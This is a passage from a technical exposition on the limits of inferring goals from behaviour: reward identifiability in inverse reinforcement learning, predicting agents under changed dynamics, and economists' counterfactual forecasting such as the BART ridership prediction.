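An agent that maximised the shaped reward defined on states and actions would keep choosing a, with an even stronger preference than before, and would miss everything it could have gained. The 4.5 was a bonus for reaching X, but the modeller had attached it to the action that led there before the swap. If she had attached it to the whole transition (state, action and next state), the bonus would have moved to b along with X, and the shaped reward would still have favoured the right action.

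### What unlimited data leave open

Economists and computer scientists call a reward function *partially identifiable* when the data narrow the possibilities to a set but do not single one out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that this also happens with data other than observed behaviour. For example, if a modeller asks people which of two paths they prefer, no number of answers will distinguish between two reward functions that rank all possible paths in the same order. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in the application, and Skalse and colleagues propose checking each source of data against each use in this way.

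Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact set for the three standard decision models. Besides potential shaping, they need a second kind of change, which they call *S′-redistribution*. It alters the rewards of individual transitions but keeps the average reward of each action the same:

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′)

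For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the modeller can add 10 to the reward for one and subtract 10 from the reward for the other. She can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

| Decision model | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same | What the policy still determines in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Which policies are best |
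| Boltzmann rational, known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Causal entropy maximisation, known weight on randomness | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank |

An agent that always chooses the best option reveals less about its goals than one that sometimes makes mistakes. If the commuter always took the bridge, we would know that the ring road was worse, but not whether by a minute or an hour. When she sometimes takes the ring road, we can estimate the difference from how often she does so. With β at 0.3, choosing the bridge 95.0% of the time and the ring road 4.7% of the time corresponds to a difference of ten minutes.

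The last column supports using goal models, but only within one environment. If the decision model is right and the helper acts in the environment where the modeller observed the behaviour, with the same dynamics and discount, any reward that fits the behaviour will lead to an optimal policy. A behaviour predictor also does well under these conditions.

### When the dynamics change

Before the destinations were swapped, action b never led to X. A modeller who assigns rewards to transitions must still choose a reward for that one, and any value would fit her data equally well. The shaped reward predicted behaviour correctly after the swap only because its formula gave that transition the right value.

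Changes in probability create the same freedom. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability in the old environment, but to X 51% of the time and Y 49% of the time in a new one. If we add 1,000 to the reward for reaching X and subtract 1,000 from the reward for reaching Y, the action's average reward stays the same in the old environment but rises by 510 − 490 = 20 in the new one. Using a million instead of a thousand would raise it by 20,000. By the transfer lemma, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that nobody could distinguish from the true one can give the action any average reward.

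Skalse and Abate prove that, as a result, no decision model whose predictions are unchanged by S′-redistribution can guarantee that the inferred reward gives even the right best policy under new dynamics. This includes all three standard models, and it holds even if the dynamics differ in only one state, by any amount. The distance between two reward functions can be measured from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any observed policy, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

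Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. (The grid wraps round, so the robot never meets an edge.) One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right, −1 for any movement to the left and 0 for movement straight up or down. A second gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for either diagonal to the right, 1 for moving straight left, −2 for either diagonal to the left and 0 for movement straight up or down. On the slippery grid, both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. But if the floor dries and the robot always moves in the direction it tries to, the best move is right under the first reward function and left under the second.

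Potential shaping causes similar trouble when the discount changes. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour through a café, and that it gets a reward of 900 for entering the café and −1,000 for leaving. With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the agent behaves as if the café didn't exist. A helper that adopted this reward with a discount of 0.89 would value the detour at 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10 and would always take it.

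These worst cases rely on large rewards that almost cancel, and few modellers would seriously propose that somebody gains 900 by entering a café. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the true reward is probably simple, and the method looks for simple rewards, only the simple candidates need to agree. A modeller could also assume that people care about where they end up and not which action took them there, which would have been enough to get the drinks machine right. Such assumptions may be very reasonable, but she cannot confirm them from her records of behaviour unless she can watch the same agent under several sets of dynamics.

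### When nobody knows how the agent decides

So far we have assumed that the modeller knows the decision model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if she has to infer it along with the reward. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The modeller has to work out R and p from the person's policy. To make this easier, they assume she knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen.

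Even then, any reward function fits. For each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Applied to the commuter, their three simplest decompositions look like this:

- She is fully rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Turning left pays 1 when the bridge is open, going straight on pays 1 when it is closed, and every other turn pays 0.
- She is anti-rational and always takes the action she values least. Turning left pays −1 when the bridge is open, going straight on pays −1 when it is closed, and every other turn pays 0.
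- She is indifferent. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner would produce the same turns whatever she wanted.

All three predict every turn she would ever make, as does the ordinary account in which she dislikes driving. Closing the bridge separated "she turns left" from "she wants a short drive", but no closure, swap or new city will separate these decompositions, because each produces her whole policy. A forecaster can therefore ignore the problem, but a helper can't, since the first account implies that she is already getting what she wants and the second that she needs protecting from her own choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits her behaviour, the helper cannot rule that one out.

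Preferring the simplest explanation may well help the modeller to guess what the commuter would do in a new city, but she can't use it to work out which part of the explanation is what the commuter wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three decompositions above consist of the policy plus a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in the right pair also gives another pair of about the same length.

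They also argue, but don't prove, that the right pair is more complicated than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. An accurate planner would have to specify, for example, how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes change within one person after some argument. The negative result doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right pair takes a single character.

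### How much rationality must we assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann think it might still be possible to infer goals. People routinely judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

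A theorem in Skalse and Abate suggests how small that number could be, although they do not present it as a reply. Suppose that in every situation the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action (or actions) most often, but its mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. A modeller who wrongly assumes softmax noise will still infer a reward function with the right best policies for that environment. This one assumption excludes the anti-rational commuter, whose most common turn would be her worst, and the indifferent one, who would have no reason to favour any turn. It doesn't exclude the commuter who simply likes turning left when the bridge is open, so the inferred reward function could still have the wrong best policies when the dynamics change.

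The assumption is also sometimes false. Alice, who put off her paper until day nine, chose the worse action on most days. Bob may choose the worse action every time he lights a cigarette. People seem to violate the assumption in exactly the situations where a helper would be most useful.

The modeller might also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand, facing an opponent who could beat her with only one possible hand but is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or his manner, provided we knew which part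 of the procedure represented the cards and which represented his manner.

### Small errors in the decision model

A modeller usually picks a decision model that is roughly right and hopes that the inferred reward will be roughly right too. Skalse and Abate show that this hope has no general basis. If she assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. If she assumes softmax choice, she can still find the best policies despite many kinds of error, but she can be sure of ranking all policies correctly only if she is wrong about nothing except β. With the entropy model, she can likewise be sure of the full ranking only if she is wrong about nothing except the weight on randomness.

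Errors about the environment are worse. If the modeller's dynamics or discount are even slightly wrong, no standard decision model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated goals. In the café example, suppose the agent's discount is 0.9 and it doesn't care about the café either way, but the modeller believes its discount is 0.89. A reward of 890 for entering and −1,000 for leaving fits what she sees, because the two cancel at a discount of 0.89. At the agent's real discount, that reward makes the detour a loss of 10. This matters because researchers in reinforcement learning often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value an agent used.

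Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred goal. Suppose coffee is worth 0.01 more than tea to the employee at the drinks machine. With β at 1, he would press the left button, for tea, 49.75% of the time. If a slight habit of reaching left raises this to 50.25%, a modeller unaware of the habit will infer that he prefers tea by the same margin. Skalse and Abate prove that any decision model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward allows such reversals. But they add that their proof only establishes this near the zero reward, where the agent hardly cares what happens, and that few real agents are likely to be there.

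These theorems concern what a modeller can guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who tried a range of decision models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could also produce large errors in the inferred reward in these experiments, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

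## Which new situations can observed behaviour still settle?

When many goals fit an agent's behaviour, a modeller can still predict what it will do in a new situation if all of those goals lead to the same prediction. At the drinks machine, she couldn't tell whether the employee liked tea or just liked the left button. Suppose the office starts charging for the left button, and the charge reduces his reward for pressing it by 1. Under either goal, pressing left is now worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as pressing right, so he will press each button half the time. She can predict this without knowing which goal is right, which she couldn't do for the swap.

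The commuter's neighbour can make a similar forecast if the council bans the left turn at her junction. Under the softmax rule, removing one turn doesn't affect the odds between the others. She used to favour the ring road over the village by about 20 to 1, so she will now take the ring road about 95% of the time. The goal model gave almost the same answer when the bridge closed, but here the neighbour doesn't need to know where she is going. His estimate would be rough, because with these probabilities she would have driven through the village only about once in 400 mornings before the ban. It also relies on the softmax rule. If she took the ring road only to run errands there, those trips would be a poor guide to her route without the left turn.

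### Payoffs that cancel

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows in general which predictions have this property. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer payoffs from decisions such as whether to enter a market. With A actions and X states, there are AX unknown payoffs. But the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the data provide only (A − 1)X independent numbers. This leaves one free number for each state, the same freedom as in potential shaping.

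They express the freedom by picking any one action J as a reference and writing the payoffs of every other action in terms of it:

r_a = M_a · r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

Here r_a lists the payoffs of action a in every state, F_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The modeller can calculate M_a and b_a from the data, but r_J could be anything. The b's also determine the choice probabilities, so she needs only the new b's to predict new behaviour.

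Suppose a policy adds a known amount g_a to the payoffs of each action. The equation must still hold for the new payoffs, so r_a + g_a = M_a(r_J + g_J) + b_a(new). Subtracting the old equation gives

b_a(new) = b_a + g_a − M_a · g_J

The unknown r_J has cancelled, so every payoff function that fits the data predicts the same response. Now suppose that the payoffs stay the same but the dynamics change, so that M_a becomes M_a(new). Then

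b_a(new) = b_a + (M_a − M_a(new)) · r_J

This time r_J remains, and payoff functions that fit the old data equally well will generally predict different behaviour. Other economists had already established both of these results. Kalouptsidi and colleagues extended them to almost any change a researcher might consider:

| Change | Do past choices settle the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to any payoff | Yes |
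| Multiplying all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
| Removing an action, with the same states remaining | Yes |
| Changing some payoffs by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group of people another group's payoffs | Only in special cases |
| Changing the transition dynamics | Generally not |

We can predict the effect of a fixed entry subsidy from a firm's past choices, but not the effect of a percentage subsidy. Suppose a firm pays 100 to enter a market and gets 60 back for its equipment when it leaves, with a discount factor of 0.95 per year. Its choices would be the same if it paid 43 to enter, got nothing back and paid 3 more for each year it stayed. (This is potential shaping, with a potential of 60 for being in the market.) A grant of 20 for new entrants has the same effect in both cases. But a subsidy that covers half the entry cost is worth 50 in the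 first case and 21.50 in the second, and we can't tell from the firm's past choices which case applies.

Researchers usually get round the ambiguity by assuming one of the costs is zero. In a simulated market, Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that setting yearly fixed costs to zero exaggerated the effect of a percentage entry subsidy. Setting the resale value to zero could even give the effect the wrong sign, because the estimated entry cost may then be negative, and a percentage cut in a negative cost takes money away from entrants.

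Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether owners plant crops had assumed that some costs of switching land use were zero. They used land prices to estimate these costs and rejected the assumption. The model with zero costs and the model with estimated costs still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, because data on past choices are enough to determine that response. But the two models predicted responses in different directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

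A modeller can settle more cases by restricting the form of the payoffs, as most published forecasts about changed dynamics do, but the restrictions have to be correct. If she would rather not make them, she can report a range of possible answers. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues developed ways to calculate such ranges and narrow them as the modeller adds mild assumptions. The 2021 results also show that a policy's effect on welfare can remain uncertain even when its effect on behaviour is settled.

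### A known goal with unknown beliefs

In these economic models, the agent knows how the world works and the modeller is unsure what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which the observer knows exactly what the agent wants but not what it believes.

They assume that the agent has a *world model*, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of other variables and hidden factors. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility under this model, and the observer can see its decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about what would follow from each decision it could take are correct in the training environment. This may be reasonable for a system that has learned by trial and error there. But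 the agent can be right about the effects of its own decisions and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed another part of the environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. In training, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two world models the system might have learned.

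| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Successful treatments in training, both models | With level 1 fixed, model 1 | With level 1 fixed, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |
| Success of treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Success of treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

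Both models match the training data exactly, including how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. For the new patients, a system with model 1 will choose treatment 1, and a system with model 2 will choose treatment 0. The observer can't learn which choice to expect by watching the system treat more of the old patients, however many it treats.

The two models make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. The second drug does nothing to these patients, so the training data show how they will fare. The models can make different predictions for the other 60%, because nobody has observed those patients at level 1.

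Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. Ruling out one decision can be enough for safety, if it is the dangerous one. Their first theorem gives the exact condition when an intervention fixes some variables at the value z. Let c be what the agent knows about the case, and let utility run from 0 to 1. For each decision d, the training data supply three numbers: m_d is how often c and z occur together, u_d is the average utility when they do, and k_d is how often the variables have some value other than z. The lowest and highest utility that a grounded agent could expect from d after the intervention are

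low(d) = u_d · m_d / (m_d + k_d)

high(d) = (u_d · m_d + k_d) / (m_d + k_d)

The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d has low(d) > high(d*). This means that d is still better than d* when she is as pessimistic about d and as optimistic about d* as the data allow.

The medical AI has no other information about its patients, so both denominators equal 1. The 40% of patients who were at level 1 anyway keep their training outcomes. The lower bound assumes that treatment fails for all of the remaining 60%, and the upper bound assumes that it succeeds for all of them. Treatment 1 succeeded for everyone in the first group, so its expected success after the intervention is between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 succeeded for half of them, so its range is 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The training data still narrow the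 possible values of the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

The system's choice would have been easier to predict if more patients had been at level 1. Suppose a share q of all patients had been at that level, with the same success rates there. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least q of the time, and treatment 0 at most 1 − q/2 of the time. Once q exceeds two thirds, the observer can be sure that the system will choose treatment 1. Behaviour after an intervention is therefore easier to predict when the intervention produces circumstances that were already common.

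### When the change is vague, or the goal is a proxy

The second drug is a precisely specified change. If the agent instead learns only that something will affect blood pressure, but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were. The agent might believe almost anything about the new conditions, so its preference between any two decisions could again lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

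Some information about the new conditions can restore part of the bound. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, and the system has been given this figure. For patients at level 1, the advantage it assigns to treatment 1 is then at least −0.55, a looser limit than −0.4. The corresponding limit for treatment 0 is still −1. The method used to derive these limits doesn't always find the tightest ones, so an agent may be more predictable than they suggest.

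The limits also loosen when the agent's beliefs about its training environment are slightly wrong. Bellot and colleagues allowed the believed probabilities to differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the believed and real probability of any event. The lowest possible advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.88 for treatment 0.

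So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's utility, but a trained system may have learned to pursue a proxy for it. For example, the medical AI might judge success by its own measure of health instead of the biomarker its designers recorded. Suppose that when the biomarker shows success, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lowest possible advantage is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0. If we assume nothing about how the two measures are related, both lower limits fall to −1 and the observer can learn nothing about the new patients from the behaviour.

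The second world model is a worst case, like the rewards of 900 and −1,000 for visiting a café. It implies that the drug would make treatment 0 work for every patient who had been at level 0, and a doctor might know enough physiology to rule this out. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing more about which hidden factors affect both blood pressure and the outcome would tighten the limits. As with rewards, this knowledge has to come from outside the behavioural data.

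The example shows that an observer can't predict an agent's behaviour from its goal without considering its beliefs. She knows that the system wants to cure its patients, but she can't say which treatment it will choose. The same was true of the commuter who hadn't heard that the bridge was closed. When a modeller puts new dynamics into a goal model and computes a new policy, she assumes that the agent also knows the new dynamics. If the prediction fails, the inferred goal may still be right, so she would need to check what the agent believed before rejecting that goal.

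### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Observing the agent under different conditions can narrow the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent is grounded in several environments, the limits on its behaviour in a new one become tighter. The same approach works for goals, provided the agent understands each environment and wants the same things in all of them.

In the example of two actions and two destinations, the shaped reward written on states and actions gave action a the same advantage as the true reward, 0.9, before somebody swapped the destinations. With softmax choice and a β of 1, both rewards imply that the agent takes a about 71% of the time before the swap, so no number of choices from that period could tell them apart. After the swap, the true reward implies that the agent takes a 29% of the time, while the shaped reward implies more than 99.9%.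 A handful of choices after the swap would therefore be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

Behaviour at a second discount can also distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour at the first. In the café example, the rewards for entering and leaving cancelled at a discount of 0.9. If we could watch a less patient agent with the same reward and a discount of 0.8, the detour would be worth 900 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 100. That agent would take the detour, while an agent that didn't care about the café would not.

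A modeller who can choose the environments can learn faster still. Amin and Singh (2016) took this approach, which later work calls environment design. Suppose the commuter always takes the fastest route and the modeller wants to know how much worse she considers the ring road. If he can delay traffic on the bridge, and tells her about it, he can look for the delay at which she switches. If he knows at the start that this delay is between 0 and 64 minutes, he can try 32, then 16 or 48, and halve the range each morning. After six mornings he will know the difference to within a minute.

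How different do two environments have to be? Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) answered this for agents that choose with some randomness, on the assumption that the modeller knows their policies exactly. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ are the two sets of dynamics, and E is a matrix that repeats each state's potential for every action available there. The columns of E − γP⁰ generate all the reward changes that potential shaping can make without affecting behaviour in environment 0, and the columns of E − γP¹ do the same for environment 1. Each block has |S| columns, but the rank can't reach 2|S| because adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments. If the rank is 2|S|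 − 1, constants are the only changes that leave behaviour unchanged in both. In a task that never ends, constants don't affect behaviour under any dynamics, so the modeller can then predict what the agent will do even under dynamics where nobody has observed it.

### Enough variety in principle, too little in practice

The rank condition is either met or not, however small the difference between the environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show why this is a problem when the modeller has only a finite record of behaviour. Their example has a good state, worth 1 per step, and a bad state, worth 0. In environment 0, the agent ends up in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does, so its choices reveal nothing about what it wants. In environment 1, it ends up there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small δ.

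The rank condition holds for any δ above zero. But if δ is small, the agent has almost no reason to avoid that action, and a modeller could easily infer the opposite goal, in which the agent wants the bad state. Suppose the agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. If δ is 0.01, it takes the action about 49.8% of the time under the true goal and 50.2% under the opposite one. The modeller would need to observe about 190,000 choices in the bad state to tell the two goals apart with 97.5% reliability. If δ were 0.1, fewer than 2,000 would be enough.

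The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to stay in the good state. A helper that adopted the opposite goal would try to leave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the helper's regret at about 4.81, where one step in the good state is worth 1.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. The reward changes that are invisible in one environment form a flat space, like a line or plane but usually with more dimensions, and *principal angles* measure how far two such spaces point in different directions. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant reward changes. The second angle, θ₂, is also zero if they share anything else. Similarly, when a navigator finds her position from bearings on two landmarks, a small error in either bearing matters little if the lines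 to the landmarks cross at a wide angle, but it can make her estimate wrong by miles if the lines are almost parallel.

Suppose the modeller finds a reward under which the observed behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of the best possible. Under some technical conditions, a helper that adopts this reward will have a regret, under any dynamics at all, of at most

ε = ε̂ / [η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)]

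where η and σ depend on the task and on how randomly the agent chooses. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker. The other constants can weaken it much further. With the standard entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks, and it gets worse as the agent's choices become less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that the modeller may need a very small ε̂ to guarantee a reasonable regret, though they have proved only that their conditions are sufficient and don't know how far the bound can be improved.

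The second guarantee covers a reward inferred from a single environment and limits its regret in new environments whose dynamics are close to the old ones, meaning that the largest principal angle is small. This is compatible with the transfer lemma, which lets a tiny change in the dynamics reverse the best policy, because the lemma's examples need enormous rewards that almost cancel, and the guarantee assumes a limit on how far apart the candidate rewards can be. In simulations on a windy grid, rewards inferred from two agents facing different wind directions transferred better when stronger wind made the two sets of dynamics differ more.

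Competition between agents makes varied evidence harder to find. If a firm's profit depends on whether a rival is present, its choices depend on its profit averaged over what it expects the rival to do. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that a modeller then needs variety in both the dynamics and the rival's behaviour, and that neither can replace the other when payoffs are unrestricted. Even a game with two states and two actions for each firm requires two sets of dynamics and three different patterns of behaviour by the rival.

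Those patterns can be almost identical and still pass the test. A rival that enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502 provides three patterns, but the payoffs would be nearly impossible to measure from them. Liu and Lin note that "Identified is not the same as measured." If the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, the modeller needs about a hundred times as much data, or about ten thousand times as much for payoffs that depend on two rivals jointly.

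They checked this on US airline routes. Where American and Southwest both appeared in the data, Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so there was little evidence of what American would do without it. Even the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest had an interval 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that span would take about 35 times as much information. An economist could therefore prove that the data determine the payoffs and still be unable to say much about how American would respond if Southwest left.

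### Acting when several goals still fit

Sometimes somebody has to act before anyone can collect more data. Suppose a colleague is going to the café next door and offers to bring back a drink for the employee who used the drinks machine. If β is 0.1, the employee's button presses fit two goals equally well. He may like tea, with tea worth 10 and coffee 0. Or he may prefer coffee by the same amount but be so superstitious about the left button that pressing it is worth another 20 to him. The café also sells juice, which he would value at 6 in either case.

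| Drink | Worth if he likes tea | Worth if he likes coffee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coffee | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Juice | 6 | 6 | 4 |

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways of choosing. The simplest is to pick any reward that fits and act as if it were the true one. The paper calls this the best-case approach, because it works well only if the modeller picks the right reward. The colleague would bring tea or coffee, depending on which goal her software found first, and might lose 10. Many popular IRL methods work this way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, adds that these methods don't estimate the loss, so the user can't tell whether the result is safe to deploy.

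She could instead guard against the worst case by choosing the drink whose largest regret is smallest. This is the juice, with which she loses exactly 4 whichever goal is true, but she then never brings him his favourite drink. In larger problems the worst case can be very hard to compute. The modeller also has to choose a limit on the size of the rewards, since some of the rewards that fit are arbitrarily large and would make every option look infinitely risky.

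Averaging over the goals avoids both extremes, but requires a probability for each goal. If the colleague thinks he is twice as likely to prefer tea as coffee, the average regret is 3.3 for tea, 4 for juice and 6.7 for coffee, so she should bring tea. At even odds, the averages are 5, 4 and 5, so she should bring juice. She would make the same choices by averaging the two rewards for each drink and picking the drink with the highest average. This shortcut also works for whole policies, so a planner doesn't have to consider every candidate reward separately.

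Choosing the probabilities is difficult. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards within some range as equally likely, a seemingly natural choice when the modeller knows nothing about the agent, favours some behaviour over others. Suppose a traveller can go to a village with one café or a town with two, and all three cafés are equally likely to be her favourite. The modeller then expects her to go to the town two times out of three, just because it has more cafés. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make every policy equally likely before the agent has done anything, and give formulas for the average reward that results. This removes the bias they identified, but giving every policy equal weight is also an assumption. Most people who have watched drivers would think a commuter more likely to drive to work than to circle the same roundabout all day.

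The worst-case calculation is useful even to somebody who prefers to average, because it measures how much the behaviour leaves unsettled for a particular purpose. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest loss that anyone can guarantee the *uninformativeness* of the data for that purpose. It is 4 for choosing a drink at the café and zero for predicting the effect of a charge on the left button. If 4 is more than the colleague is willing to risk, she needs more evidence about what he likes, because no method of choosing between the drinks can guarantee a smaller loss.

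## Do models of people's preferences predict better in new settings?

Economists have spent decades forecasting how people will respond to taxes, prices and services that do not exist yet. If goal models have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions, it should show up in these forecasts. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak explained when a forecaster needs to know what produces the behaviour, and when a relation fitted to past data is enough.

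His example was a monopolist whose product the government taxes. Suppose she can sell q units at a price of 20 − q pounds each, they cost her nothing to make, and the tax is 4 pounds per unit. Her profit is

(20 − q − 4) · q = 16q − q²

She can find the best output without knowing anything about her customers or the tax. She tries several outputs, fits a curve to the profits and settles on 8 units, which earn her 64 pounds. Then the tax rises to 10 pounds, and the true curve becomes 10q − q². The best output is now 5 units, which would earn her 25 pounds. If she trusted the old curve, she would keep making 8 units and earn only 16 pounds.

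Marschak concluded that a fitted relation is enough while the structure behind it stays the same, but that a forecaster needs some knowledge of the structure once a policy changes it. How much she needs depends on the decision. The monopolist has to know that she pays the tax on every unit she sells, so that she can subtract the extra 6 pounds from the 16, but not how the 16 divides between what customers will pay and what the government was already taking. If the tax had often changed in the past, she could have fitted profit to output and tax together without any theory, like the neighbour whose table recorded the state of the bridge.

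Robert Lucas applied the argument to whole economies in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time compared policies using large systems of equations fitted to past income, spending and prices. Lucas objected that many of these equations describe how people respond to their circumstances, and that a new policy can change those responses by changing what people expect.

Suppose households like to keep their spending steady and can save or borrow at 5% interest. A one-off bonus of £1,000 lets a household spend about £48 more every year, while a permanent rise of £1,000 a year lets it spend the full £1,000. If all past income changes had been temporary, an economist would find that households spend about 5p of each extra pound, and might predict the same for a permanent tax cut. But households would spend almost all of it, even though their preferences had not changed. Lucas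 accepted that the equations could forecast well in the short run, but denied that this made them any use for comparing policies.

Both arguments show what a fitted relation cannot do. But to show that economists can measure preferences well enough to do better, somebody has to make a forecast and compare it with what people did.

### A new railway and a school subsidy

In 1972, before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed 771 commuters about how they travelled to work. No commuter had ever chosen BART, so a table of past choices would have had no entries for it. McFadden described each way of travelling by features such as its cost and the time spent riding, walking and waiting. He used the softmax rule to estimate how much each feature mattered to commuters, then described BART by the same features and predicted how many would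 use it.

| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Car pool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART, which relied on overall traffic patterns, had been 15%. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden admitted that his team had been lucky to come so close. The standard error of his team's forecast was 2.5 percentage points, so any share from about 1% to 11% would have been consistent with their model. The official forecast lies outside that range.

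The model's predictions for individuals were much less certain. Of the 631 commuters in the later survey, 39 took BART. The model had given those 39 an average probability of 29% of doing so, compared with about 5% for everyone else. A planner could use this forecast to decide how many trains to run, but someone using it to guess which neighbours would take the train would usually have been unsure.

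The second forecast concerned a Mexican programme called Progresa, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school from third to ninth grade. To measure the effect, the government randomly chose 320 villages to receive the money in 1998 and made another 186 wait.

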